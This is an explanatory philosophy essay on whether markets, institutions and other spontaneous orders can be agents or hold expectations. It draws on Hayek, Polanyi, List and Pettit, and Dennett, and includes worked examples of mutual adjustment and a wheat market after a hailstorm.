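# Can markets, institutions and other spontaneous orders be agents, and can they have expectations?

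## What is a spontaneous order, and how does it differ from an organisation?

A spontaneous order is a pattern of coordinated activity that arises when many people follow rules and adjust to one another, without anyone arranging the whole. Markets, languages, the common law and the scientific community are the usual examples. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist and political philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form. He contrasted it with an organisation, in which somebody arranges the parts for a purpose.

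An army feeds its soldiers by organisation. A staff officer works out the rations and orders a depot to send a set amount of bread to a camp by Thursday. If the bread doesn't arrive, someone's plan has failed. Paris is also fed every day, but no one plans the whole city's supply. Farmers, millers, drivers and bakers each watch a few prices and customers to decide what to grow, buy, carry or bake. Bruce Caldwell, Hayek's biographer, used the feeding of Paris in *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (Cato Unbound, 2009) as a case where anyone can see that an order exists without a plan behind it.

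People still talk about spontaneous orders and organisations in much the same way. They say that the general staff expects an attack and the market expects a cut in interest rates, or that the army wants the bridge and the market wants reassurance. This raises two questions. The first is when, if ever, a system that nobody directs should count as an agent, meaning a system organised to pursue goals in the light of representations of its surroundings. The second is whose expectations are meant when someone says that the market expects something, or that an institution has no expectations. Hayek did not put either question in quite these words, but his account of order bears on both.

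### Cosmos and taxis

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973, Hayek (1982) used two classical Greek words to distinguish kinds of order. He called a made order *taxis*, which could mean an order of battle, and a grown order *kosmos*, or cosmos, which originally meant a right order in a state or community. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, first published in 1964, Hayek (1981) had already made the same distinction in English, calling the first an organisation and the second a spontaneous or "polycentric" order. He cited the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for the term "polycentric".

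According to Hayek, a taxis is relatively simple, because its maker has to be able to survey it. It is usually concrete, meaning that a person can perceive it by inspection, as with a battle line. It also serves, or once served, a purpose of its maker. A cosmos need not have any of these features.

Hayek's case for spontaneous orders depends heavily on their complexity. A planner can use only the facts that reach him, but each member of a spontaneous order responds to his own circumstances, so the resulting pattern reflects far more facts than any one person could know. Small and simple spontaneous orders also exist; Hayek claims only that there is no limit to how complex they can become. The drawback is less control over the details. Hayek illustrated this with a school experiment in which iron filings lie on a sheet of paper above a magnet. Someone who knows the physics can predict that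 the filings will form chains along the lines of force, but not which lines, because that depends on the position, weight and roughness of every filing and on the bumps in the paper. Similarly, a legislature that rewrites contract law can change the general character of a market but cannot predict who will sell what to whom.

Hayek called a cosmos, or spontaneous order, "abstract" because it consists of relations that can persist while all its members, and even their number, change. Everyone who sold bread in Paris in 1880 is dead, but the price of a loaf still bears some relation to the price of flour. We can't observe that relation directly and have to reconstruct it with the help of a theory. Hayek thought this was partly why people call an economy chaotic.

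Such an order is held together by rules that its members follow, whether or not they could state them. Most speakers of a language, for example, could not write its grammar. But regular behaviour alone does not guarantee order. The molecules of a gas move in a perfectly regular way and produce what physicists call perfect disorder. A society whose members all tried to kill, or fled from, anyone they met would also be regular but have no order. The rules of a spontaneous order also differ in kind from those inside an organisation. An army's rules fill the gaps that commands leave, so the cook's rules differ from the sentry's, and both make sense only in light of the commander's aims. The rules of a spontaneous order have to apply to whole classes of people regardless of their aims. Contract law is the same for a baker saving for a second shop as for one who wants to retire.

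Hayek concluded that a government can improve a spontaneous order by revising its general rules, but not by issuing isolated commands to its members, because the government does not know the circumstances they are adjusting to.

The point about purpose matters most for agency. Hayek reasoned that because no outside agency created a cosmos, the order itself can have no purpose, though the people living within it may use it for their own purposes. He tolerated biologists calling behaviour "purposive" when it merely tends to preserve an order, but he preferred the word "function".

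But even if nobody made a thing, it doesn't seem to follow that it has no purpose. Hayek counted organisms among the spontaneous orders, and it seems natural to say that a fox is trying to catch a hen, though nobody assembled the fox. He distinguished organisms from societies on the grounds that the parts of a mature organism mostly keep fixed places, their number stays roughly constant, and the whole is visible. None of these differences obviously settles whether a thing can have goals. So the argument supports a narrower claim than Hayek wanted, that a spontaneous order inherits no purpose from a maker. A separate argument is needed to show whether some spontaneous orders have goals of their own.

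### Whose expectations make an order

Hayek defines an order as a state of affairs in which many elements are so related that someone who knows one part of the whole can form expectations about the rest that are correct, or at least have a good chance of proving correct. For example, a shopper who has seen the price of tomatoes at three stalls can make a fair guess about the price at the fourth. How orderly something is depends on how many features of the rest can be predicted from the known part, and how reliably. Hayek conceded that markets give only a certain probability that the relations people expect will hold.

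On this definition, the expectations belong to an outside observer or a participant. The iron filings form an order without expecting anything. A person can therefore describe a market as highly ordered, with many grounds for prediction, without implying that the market itself predicts anything.

Unlike the filings, the elements of a society have expectations and act on them. Hayek describes order in social life as a "matching of the intentions and expectations" on which different people act. He had approached this idea decades earlier through the economist's concept of equilibrium, in *Economics and knowledge* (Hayek, 1937), an address he gave to the London Economic Club in November 1936. He wrote there that he had long suspected the concept has a clear meaning only for the actions of a single person (passage reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education; FEE, 2017). He thought that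 economists who apply it to several independent people introduce, without saying so, something of a different character.

One person's actions are in equilibrium when they fit together as parts of one plan. With many people there are many plans, and Hayek took equilibrium to mean that these plans are compatible. Suppose a baker plans to buy ten sacks of flour on Friday at €30 a sack, and a miller plans to sell ten sacks on Friday at the same price. Each plan contains an expectation about what the other person will do, and both expectations can come true. If the miller plans to sell only six, at least one of them will find that their expectation was wrong and have to revise their plan.

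People can have compatible plans without sharing a plan. The baker and the miller need not know each other's reasons, and neither has any view about the bread supply of Paris. The plans of several hundred thousand people can still fit together, even if nobody has all of them in mind. "Equilibrium" then refers to a relation among many people's expectations, and it would take a further argument to call it the market's own expectation.

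Hayek went on to use the fitting of plans to compare economic systems. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 essay that Econlib publishes online, he asked which is more likely to succeed: putting all the relevant knowledge at the disposal of one central authority, or giving individuals whatever extra knowledge they need to fit their plans with those of others. He did not suppose that markets ever make all plans fit. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he argued that expectations come to correspond in a market partly through the disappointment of some of them. The baker who counted on last year's price of flour finds out otherwise and changes his plans. (Which expectations the law ought to protect is a further matter.)

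### Where an order came from and how it runs

Much of Hayek's argument about "grown" and "made" orders concerns how an order works now rather than how it began, and in 1973 he explicitly separated the two. The rules underlying a spontaneous order may have developed without design, but he wrote that it is at least conceivable for such an order to rest entirely on deliberately made rules. The order would still be spontaneous, because its particular content would depend on facts that the designers of the rules did not and could not know.

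Nine years earlier, Hayek had written that the genetic and functional aspects of these orders "can never be fully separated", which seems to conflict with his later statement. But the two statements may be about different things. The earlier one comes from a passage on explanation, where he compares the slow growth of language and law with the daily re-forming of market relations under conditions that evolution has shaped. Someone can believe that history helps to explain an order and still treat how the order works now as a separate fact. Even so, Hayek's position is ambiguous, and the ambiguity persists among his readers. In *What Is Spontaneous Order?*, Luban (2020) found that the term covers several distinct ideas, some of which define a spontaneous order by how it functions now and others by its historical origins.

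Four familiar cases look like this when one asks about origin and operation separately.

| System | Where its rules came from | Who directs it now |
|---|---|---|
| A firm | Founders and managers wrote most of them | Managers, for the firm as a whole |
| Trading on a stock exchange | The body that runs the exchange wrote the trading rules | Nobody chooses the overall pattern of trades and prices |
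| The common law | Judges built them up case by case | Judges decide cases; no judge arranges the whole |
| The English language | Speakers' habits | Nobody |

A spontaneous order can form under deliberately designed rules, as it does on a stock exchange. The term "stock exchange" covers both the company that owns the exchange and the trading that takes place under its rules. The company is an ordinary organisation whose chief executive can suspend trading or change the fee schedule, while the trading is a spontaneous order. Similarly, one man invented Esperanto, but insofar as a community now speaks it, nobody directs what its speakers do with it.

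A single group can also change how it works from one day to the next. Hayek's example was a small tribe or band that follows convention, without commands, for most of its daily routine, but hunts or fights under the direction of a chief. Its history is the same in both cases, so whether it acts as one surely depends on how it is working at the time. Similarly, a firm would be no less able to make decisions if its rulebook turned out to have accumulated by accident.

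Hayek treated families, farms, firms and governments as organisations within the wider spontaneous order he called society. He gave government a special place among them, comparing its enforcement of the general rules to the work of a factory's maintenance squad, which keeps the machinery running but does not decide what the factory produces.

Hayek used the word "institution" for both spontaneous orders and organisations. In the 1964 essay, the institutions are language, morals, law, writing and money, which are systems of rules or practices. In the 1973 book, he includes "public institutions including government" in a list of organisations. Ordinary usage also covers both. Money and the Bank of England are both institutions, but only the Bank has a committee that meets, votes and publishes a forecast. The claim that institutions have no expectations may therefore be obvious or contentious,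 depending on whether it is about money or the Bank.

### Hayek's warning about words

Hayek thought that ordinary language makes these mistakes hard to avoid. He argued that it developed over millennia in which people could conceive of order only as the product of design, so nearly every word for an orderly structure suggests that somebody arranged it. He distinguished two errors, though the boundary between them is not sharp. The first is to attribute a mind to society, which is anthropomorphism or animism proper. The second, slightly more sophisticated error is to believe that some distinct agent designed society's order, which he called constructivism. For most purposes he was content to call both anthropomorphism.

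He distrusted many phrases, including those that say society "acts", "rewards" people, "values" services, has a "will", or is "responsible for" or "guilty of" something, and those that say the economy "distributes" resources. His later attack on social justice grew out of this list. He allowed that scientists can borrow human words safely. A physicist who says that one body "acts" on another misleads nobody, because everyone in the field understands the technical sense. "Society acts" has no such settled sense, so people hear it in the human sense.

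The use of the word "function" illustrates the mistake. In Hayek's view, private property does serve a function in maintaining the order of society. People with this habit of thought conclude that owners perform the function because some authority directs them to, or that some authority should direct them, but neither conclusion follows.

This is good advice about inference, but it is weaker than it may look as an argument that society could not be an agent. It assumes that the human associations of "acts" and "wants" are false of society, which is what an opponent would dispute. The argument also depends partly on Hayek's definition of "society" as the spontaneous overall order. When discussing government, he wrote that what acts or pursues a policy is always the organisation, so he objected to saying that a group acts only when nobody organises the group.

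### Does the line move with the observer?

All of this depends on being able to tell spontaneous orders from organisations. In *Four Problems with Spontaneous Order*, Timothy Sandefur (2009), a lawyer sympathetic to much of Hayek's politics, denied that they differ in principle. He argued that whether an order counts as made or grown depends on how much of its context the observer considers. A firm's new paperwork policy is a made order when considered alone, since an executive thought of it and imposed it, but it is also one of millions of experiments in the market. The United States Constitution is a plan that a group of men wrote down, and it is also an episode in the long growth of Anglo-American law. Sandefur concluded that if every made order is part of some grown one, Hayek cannot use the distinction to criticise planning.

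John Hasnas, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, replied in the same exchange on Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online forum. He first proposed that a constructed order has a designated final decision maker and a spontaneous order has none. Sandefur applied this test to a corporation. He argued that the chief executive answers to the board and the board to the shareholders, but who the shareholders are depends on the stock market, which responds to sales, so the final decision maker is millions of consumers. Sandefur also cited Wal-Mart, whose head office left hiring, promotion and many pricing decisions to the managers of individual stores.

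Hasnas then withdrew the word "final" and restated the test. He now held that a constructed order has "a human agency authorized to make collective choices for the entire order". He answered the point about zooming in and out by saying that Sandefur had moved from one order to another, and had not shown a single order changing its character. In a firm, the things in order are employees, and managers can choose for all of them. In a market, they are firms and customers, and nobody can choose for them all. A nation has a government that can make such choices, but no one can decide for all the states on the planet. Like most large organisations, Wal-Mart leaves room for smaller spontaneous orders inside it.

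This is the best reply to Sandefur, and it mostly succeeds. The observer chooses which set of elements to ask about, but whether anyone has authority over that whole set is then a matter of fact. The regress from the chief executive to the consumer also confuses influence with authority. Customers who stop buying a firm's bread may force it to close a bakery, but the board makes that decision in the firm's name. Caldwell's own answer, that he knows a spontaneous order when he sees one, is much less useful to a sceptic. There was less disagreement about the politics than the length of the exchange suggests. Hasnas accepted that an order is not good merely because it arose spontaneously, and argued for grown law on the ground that it tends to produce more peaceful cooperation.

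The test is hard to apply when authority is divided, as in the common law. Hasnas objected that Hayek, who wanted judges to tend the law's growth, was seeking something contradictory, a spontaneous order in which certain people may choose for everyone. But Hasnas seems to face a difficulty too. A judge who decides a dispute binds the two parties, and through precedent may bind later courts on that point, but does not choose the whole body of law. Whether that is a collective choice "for the entire order" depends on how much of the order one authority has to cover, and Hasnas set no threshold.

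## How do many independent centres coordinate without a director?

If nobody has the authority to choose for a whole order, something else has to make its parts fit together. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born physical chemist who moved from Berlin to Manchester in the 1930s, worked out in detail what that could be. He gradually gave up chemistry for economics and philosophy, partly because of a dispute about science. A group of British scientists, impressed by the Soviet delegates to a 1931 congress in London, wanted research to serve practical social needs under public direction. Struan Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, reads Polanyi's essay "The Growth of Thought in Society" (1941) as an answer to that movement.

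In the essay, Polanyi distinguished made orders from grown ones, much as Hayek later did. One of his examples of a grown order was water settling in a jug. Gravity and the walls of the jug act on all the water alike, and the forces between the particles arrange them. He called the result a "dynamic order", a term he took from the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler.

An economy adjusts in a similar way, except that it never comes to rest. Suppose a bicycle maker expands and buys more steel. The price of steel rises a little, so a bedstead maker switches to wood, which raises the price of timber for a furniture maker. Each of them responds to the situation left by earlier decisions, and in doing so changes it for someone else. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment. It can also work without prices. A judge consults earlier decisions and adds one that later judges will consult. Scientists consult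 one another's results and also compete, and by 1951 Polanyi had added that they try to persuade one another. Jacobs reports that Polanyi thought planning was usually more efficient for a small number of units.

By 1948 Polanyi was calling the same thing "spontaneous order". Scholars dispute who coined the phrase. Jacobs credits Polanyi, because the phrase first appears in Hayek's work in 1960, on two pages, one of which reproduces a passage from Polanyi. Agnès Festré notes in *Michael Polanyi's vision of economics* (2019) that a later article defends Hayek's claim. The two men had known each other since at least 1938, and Hayek edited the journal that published the 1941 essay, so it may be impossible to say who influenced whom.

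### Adjusting one centre at a time

The word "polycentric" primarily describes a kind of task, one in which the right setting for each of several elements depends on the settings of all the others. Polanyi's example was a framework of straight rods joined at the nodes, with the top node nailed to a support and a weight hung from the framework. To calculate the framework's shape under the weight, an engineer would have to work out how every rod affects every other, directly and through all the rest. Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a blog post on Polanyi, reproduces the example and his description of a shortcut, which is to deal with "one centre at a time while supposing the others to be fixed".

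A case with three linked quantities shows how the shortcut works. Stretch an elastic cord between two nails at the same height, tie three evenly spaced knots in it, and hang a weight from the middle knot. Call the distances by which the knots sink *a*, *b* and *c*, in centimetres. For small movements each outer knot comes to rest halfway between its neighbours, and the middle knot comes to rest a fixed distance below the halfway point, say 4 cm. So:

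*a* = *b*/2  
*b* = (*a* + *c*)/2 + 4  
*c* = *b*/2

We start with the cord straight. We move the first knot to where it should be given the positions of the others, do the same for the second and then the third, and start again from the first.

| Round | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Final position | 4 | 8 | 4 |

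Every round after the first halves the remaining error. Nobody has to solve the three equations together. Someone who moved only the first knot would need to look only at the second, and could do their part without knowing there was a weight.

In a market, nobody keeps the others still while one firm adjusts. With the cord, this affects only the speed. If all three knots move at once, each responding to where the others just were, the middle one reaches 6 cm in the third round instead of the second. But in general, neither adjusting in turn nor adjusting all at once is sure to work. Suppose each of two growers plants 10 fields minus twice what the other planted. They would be in balance at 3⅓ fields each. If one starts at 3, the other plants 4, the first cuts back to 2, the other goes up to 6, and the first would then have to plant minus 2. Adjustment settles only when people don't overreact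 to one another, and in Polanyi's framework the physics guarantees that.

Even when adjustment settles, the result may not be good. The economist Paul Frijters objected in a comment under the blog post that social systems react, but "not always for the better". Polanyi seems to have agreed with much of this. *The Government of Dynamic Systems* (1948), a typescript that appears to be his own draft, calls the old claim that free exchange maximises satisfaction "excessive". A market finds whatever optimum its laws and customs allow, as water finds its lowest level in whatever vessel holds it. The optimum changed in 1875, when Lord Shaftesbury's bill stopped British parents from hiring out small boys to climb chimneys, and mutual adjustment does nothing by itself to bring about such a change.

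Mutual adjustment doesn't require minds either. Polanyi applied the principle to a sack of potatoes in *Society, Economics, and Philosophy*, a collection of his papers. The knobs of each potato fit into the hollows of the next about as well as a team of engineers could arrange them after weeks of planning. In the 1948 typescript, a committee of zoologists tries to work out how many rabbits each hillside on Earth can support. They would never finish, but a few pairs of rabbits let loose would produce that distribution by breeding, though it was "willed as a whole by no rabbit". So mutual adjustment among its parts isn't enough to make a market an agent.

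### Counting the relations

Polanyi also wanted to prove that a central office could not do the same job. Gábor István Bíró's *Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning* (2021) traces how Polanyi moved from criticising the public emotion behind planning to arguing that a planned economy is unmanageable as a matter of logic. The argument starts from the "span of control", a management-theory term for the number of people or relations that one superior can handle. V. A. Graicunas's *Relationship in Organization* (1933) had based the idea on psychologists' finding that a person can attend to only a few things at once.

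In "Planning and Spontaneous Order" (1948), whose diagrams Festré reproduces, Polanyi drew a pyramid of authority. A leader has three subordinates, each of them has three, and each of those has three. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 relations between a superior and a subordinate, for 27 people at the bottom. The number of relations per person at the bottom stays below 1½ however many levels one adds. Beside the pyramid he drew nine people who all adjust directly to one another. Festré counts 9 × 8 = 72 relations among them, which includes every pair twice. Counting each pair once, as in the pyramid, gives 36.

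Festré's general formula uses one letter both for the levels of the pyramid and for the people in the network, so it does not compare like with like. It is easier to compare the two with the same number *n* of people doing the work. The pyramid then has 3(*n* − 1)/2 relations and the network has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Suppose that people can readjust each relation once a day:

| People doing the work | Daily readjustments, pyramid | Daily readjustments, network | Network ÷ pyramid |
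|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 36 | 3 |
| 27 | 39 | 351 | 9 |
| 81 | 120 | 3,240 | 27 |

The network's advantage is *n*/3, so it grows in proportion to the number of people. Polanyi himself put the ratio at 1 to *n*. According to Jacobs, he concluded that placing 100,000 businesses under central control would cut both their adjustments and the overall rate of production to one hundred-thousandth of their former level. He noted with some satisfaction that this went further than Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who implied that planning is possible by warning that it leads to servitude.

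The conclusion about production doesn't follow from the count, because a steelworks that nobody readjusts today can keep making the same steel it made yesterday. The conclusion about adjustments is more interesting, but it depends on several assumptions.

The width of the span matters little. If each superior has ten subordinates instead of three, there are fewer managers and therefore fewer relations, and the network's advantage rises slightly, to 0.45*n*. The hierarchy thus compares worse with the network when its managers can supervise more people, which suggests that the count doesn't measure what managers can do. Herbert Simon had already complained, in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), that the accepted principles of administration, including a limited span of control, come in contradictory pairs, and that the theory gives no way to choose between them.

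Polanyi's argument depends more on the assumption that people in a hierarchy adjust only to their superiors. In real firms, the sales office calls the warehouse without asking the chief executive. Graicunas counted relations among subordinates, and those involving groups of them, as part of the superior's burden. By his formula, a superior with five subordinates has 100 relations to think about. Polanyi's pyramid includes only the five between the superior and each individual subordinate.

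The comparison counts a relation between every possible pair of firms in the network. With 100,000 businesses that is about five billion relations, most of them between firms that have never heard of each other. If each firm instead deals with twenty others, the network has a million relations against the pyramid's 150,000, an advantage of about seven to one however many firms there are. Polanyi could answer that prices connect firms that never meet, as in the example of the bicycles and the bedsteads. But then the firms are all responding to the same few prices, and 100,000 firms responding to the price of steel make 100,000 adjustments, far fewer than five billion.

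Finally, the pyramid has to settle each relation by a separate decision, whereas a head office can also change thousands of relations at once with a general order, such as an instruction to every branch to cut its fuel use by a tenth. The typescript accepts this and, like Hayek, concludes that the authorities have to govern a market mainly through general laws. But such laws ignore particulars. A traffic policeman may hold up a surgeon on the way to a patient to let through an old lady out for a drive, because nobody can weigh each traveller's reasons at every crossing.

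Polanyi's argument still supports a useful claim, though a weaker one than the impossibility he wanted to prove. A central office cannot make separate and timely decisions about the dealings of every firm in a large economy. How much this limits central direction depends on how many dealings there are and how many of them a general order can cover.

### The jigsaw puzzle and scientific opinion

People can work at the same task without being coordinated. In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) Polanyi mentioned women shelling peas and the members of a chess team, whose results add up. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, turned this into a test by asking whether the total would change if the members were isolated from one another. The women would shell as many peas as before, but scientists would work for a while on the problems they already had and then run out of good ones. Scientists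 are therefore coordinated in some way, though no one directs them.

He explained how with the example of a giant jigsaw puzzle that has to be finished quickly. The helpers do best when they all build one puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches a stretch of the edge and a batch of loose pieces, and whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible next. Dividing the pieces equally among helpers who work separately is useless, since few of the pieces in any one lot will fit together. Giving every helper a full set of duplicates is hardly better, because the team will do little more than its best member would do alone. If a supervisor decided every move, the helpers would only carry out instructions, and the team would be about as good as the supervisor.

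Coordination is easier in the jigsaw example than in research. A jigsaw has one solution, everyone wants to finish it, and anyone can see at a glance whether a piece fits. In science, somebody has to judge whether a result is sound and whether it matters, and each scientist can do that for only a small part of the whole. Polanyi recognised this and asked how such specialists could form a joint opinion.

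Polanyi answered that scientists' competences overlap. An astronomer can judge a good deal of physics, some physicists can judge some chemistry, and some chemists can judge some physiology. Where two specialists can judge the same work, they tend to agree about it, and chains of such agreements link astronomy to medicine although nobody understands both. Polanyi thought that uniform standards come to hold across the whole of science through these "overlapping neighbourhoods". He concluded that scientific opinion is "not held by any single human mind" but exists in thousands of fragments, and that each scientist endorses the rest at second hand. Hayek had similarly written of markets in 1945, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, that the whole acts as one market because its members' limited fields of vision overlap.

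This could mean that science, as a body, believes things, or only that many people have beliefs about small areas and trust their neighbours about the rest. For example, a few virologists have examined the evidence that a certain virus causes a certain fever, and believe it on that basis. A biochemist believes it because she can follow some of the evidence and knows the virologists are careful. An astronomer who has heard of it believes it because the medical people do. Once we have listed everyone's beliefs, their reasons and their trust in one another, it is hard to see what further belief we could attribute to science itself.

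Nobody has surveyed everything that science holds, but it does not follow that some larger mind believes all of it. The claims may not even be consistent with each other. In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated an age for the Earth that many geologists thought far too short. If someone asks what science believed about the Earth's age in 1880, the most informative answer is an account of who believed what.

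The other reading gains support from how uniformly scientists can respond without consulting one another. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up as much as a hundred electron volts to a metal wire, which would have been revolutionary if true. When Polanyi asked physicists about the experiments, they could find no fault in them, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. These physicists had similar training and similar views about what atoms can do, which seems enough to explain why each of them dismissed the result, even if their agreement looks like a decision by physics as a whole.

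Overlap also doesn't guarantee uniform standards. Suppose that editors in adjoining fields mark papers out of 100 and that their pass marks never differ by more than 5 points. Across ten links, the pass marks at the two ends could differ by 50 points even though every pair of neighbours roughly agreed. Common training or journals that cover many fields might prevent this drift. So scientific opinion, as Polanyi describes it, is probably best understood as a network of individual beliefs that people hold partly on trust. The network determines who gets posts, grants and space in journals, which no member of it could do alone.

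That power also limits how free the members are. Polanyi insisted that scientists exercise authority over each other and that nobody stands above them all, but he admitted that distinguished scientists have more authority than young ones. Jacobs thinks this is a large concession, because leading scientists can speed up a whole line of research or deprive it of resources. He infers that an order can lack a central director without giving its members much freedom.

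### Does coordination need a shared end?

Polanyi regarded the market as a special case of mutual adjustment. Traders adjust to prices as scientists adjust to published results, but prices also give traders a reason to act, because they gain or lose money. Polanyi thought scientists' reason came from professional standards, which rest on a shared belief that there is a truth to discover and that scientists are obliged to pursue it. Without that belief, a scientist would have no reason to respect a rival's inconvenient result.

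Traders need no such common devotion. In 1951 Polanyi wrote that the economic order serves only the "momentary material interest" of the people in it, whereas judges' decisions build up a lasting system of legal thought. His 1948 typescript is less clear, because in it he gives every dynamic order, including markets, a "joint purpose". For markets, this purpose is a general wish that exchange should leave people better off, and it belongs to the community that permits the market. The traders pursue profit, and Polanyi argues that they could not do their part properly in any other way.

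This differs from Hayek's view, in which a cosmos has no purpose. Jacobs observes that in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* Hayek never described science as a spontaneous order and treated it as an organisation, probably because scientists share a single goal. That classification seems wrong, since no one assigns scientists their tasks. Whether anyone directs the members is a separate question from whether they all want the same thing. Nor is a shared goal yet a goal of the group, just as a crowd hurrying to catch the same train has no destination beyond those of its members.

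The political economists Paul Aligica and Vlad Tarko have proposed conditions for polycentricity that leave ends out altogether. In their tentative definition, a polycentric system is a social system that has

- many centres that make decisions,
- powers for each centre that are limited but its own to use, and
- an overarching set of rules that applies to all of them.

Both science and the market meet these conditions. An army doesn't, because a platoon has only the powers its superiors delegate to it. The sack of potatoes doesn't either, because it makes no decisions. The third condition matches Polanyi's insistence that the state has to supply a market with laws of property and contract. According to the typescript, "planned production for community consumption" and the idea of a completely free market were both foolish slogans.

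However, the women shelling peas also meet the three conditions if each decides how to shell her own bowl and they all follow the rules of the kitchen. Isolating them from one another would still change nothing. To exclude them, the definition would need a fourth condition, that what each centre does depends on what the others have done.

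## What must a system have to be an agent, and does a market have it?

If rabbits on a hillside and potatoes in a sack can arrange themselves, an agent must have more than parts that adjust to one another. Philosophers disagree about what else it needs, and some definitions are so broad that a market qualifies. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, collects several of these from biology and computing. One, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A wheat market can easily be viewed that way, so the definition doesn't help much.

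More demanding tests look at a system's internal states, at how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour, or at whether the system keeps itself going. It helps to apply them all to the same simple market. Suppose that when wheat costs €*p* a sack, buyers want 120 − 2*p* thousand sacks a week and sellers offer 4*p* thousand. At €20 both figures are 80 and the market clears, meaning that everyone who wants to trade at that price can do so. Then hail ruins part of the crop, and sellers offer 30 thousand fewer sacks at any given price. Buyers who go short bid more. If the price rises each week by €1 for every 10 thousand sacks of shortage, the following happens:

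| Week | Price (€) | Wanted (thousands) | Offered (thousands) | Shortage (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 23.00 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 3 | 24.20 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 24.68 | 70.64 | 68.72 | 1.92 |
| Final position | 25.00 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Someone who saw only these figures might think the market was looking for its clearing price and had nearly found it by the fourth week.

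### Representations, motivations and actions

In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit judge whether a system is an agent by what its internal states do, whatever it is made of. They require an agent to have representational states, which register how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things are to be. It must also be able to process these states and act when the world doesn't match the specification. Their simplest example is a small robot on a table top that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. The robot need not be conscious or able to speak.

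The wheat market does better on this test than one might expect. Its price varies with the scarcity of wheat, as a representation should. The market moves towards zero shortage from either a shortage or a surplus. Changes in the price also affect what people do, since a higher price leads merchants to sell off their stocks and bakers to use more rye.

But the price seems to combine two functions that are separate in the robot. One of the robot's states registers a fallen cylinder and another makes it set cylinders upright, and an engineer could change either without changing the other. The wheat price mixes facts about the crop with facts about what people want. If there had been no hail but a fashion for cake had raised demand by 30 thousand sacks at every price, the price would also have settled at €25. An economist could distinguish the two cases by the quantity sold, which is 70 thousand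 sacks after the hail and 100 thousand after the rise in demand. But the price can settle without anything in the market making that inference.

Another problem is that many things return to a resting place. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it, and nobody thinks it has a goal. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria. If that is right, we need a reason to call the clearing price a goal of the market and not merely its equilibrium. One natural reason would be that the market finds another way to that price when something blocks the usual one. The marble can't do that, but a reasonably good robot would go round a book that stood between it and a cylinder.

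### When talk of beliefs and desires earns its place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied agency more closely to prediction. We could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits or studying its program, but it is usually much easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do in that position. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. We don't also have to find out first whether the object "really" has beliefs.

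In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called mild realism, on which agency is more than a matter of convenience. He argued that a method of prediction can succeed only if it exploits some order in the world, and that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, according to how many of their neighbours are on. Small clusters called gliders travel across the grid. Someone who tracks the gliders can predict the grid from far less information than someone who records every cell, although gliders appear nowhere in the rules. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in the same way.

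The intentional stance gives us no advantage in predicting the price in the weeks after the hail. From "the market wants to clear and has found out about the hail", we can predict that the price will rise. We can predict the same from "the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer", which is about as short and, with the figures above, also lets us calculate the size of the rise.

Jonathan Bennett thought Dennett should have ruled such cases out. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposed a "unity condition", under which we may use intentional concepts only where they unify otherwise disparate episodes. A thermostat fails this condition, presumably because it does much the same thing by the same mechanism every time. A fox that digs under the fence on Monday and waits by the gate on Tuesday meets it, because the two actions have little in common until we suppose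 that the fox is after a hen.

The best case for treating the market like the fox comes from price caps. Suppose that after the hail the government caps the price at €20, and buyers want 80 thousand sacks but sellers offer only 50 thousand. Queues form outside the merchants' yards. Some merchants mix in poorer grain, and others sell only to customers who privately pay a little extra. Buyers seem to make up for the lower price through waiting, poorer quality or bribes. One could say that the market is pushing back against the cap, because it wants to clear and will find a way to.

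With only 50 thousand sacks on sale, the queue lengthens until a sack costs the last buyer €35 in money and time together, since that is the price at which buyers want 50 thousand. If an hour of their time is worth €10, they'll wait an hour and a half per sack. The queue therefore makes wheat cost that buyer more than the €25 it would have cost without the cap, and it brings no more wheat to market, because merchants earn nothing from the time buyers spend waiting. But if every buyer pays the merchant €5 on the side, the merchant receives €25 and the market returns to 70 thousand sacks.

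If the market had the goal of returning to its old position, the queue would be a poor way of pursuing it. If its goal is only to match demand with supply at some total cost, then any outcome in which people stop competing for wheat will do, and we learn very little from the supposed goal. Whether queues or bribes emerge depends on how honest the merchants are, how often inspectors visit and how much spare time the buyers have.

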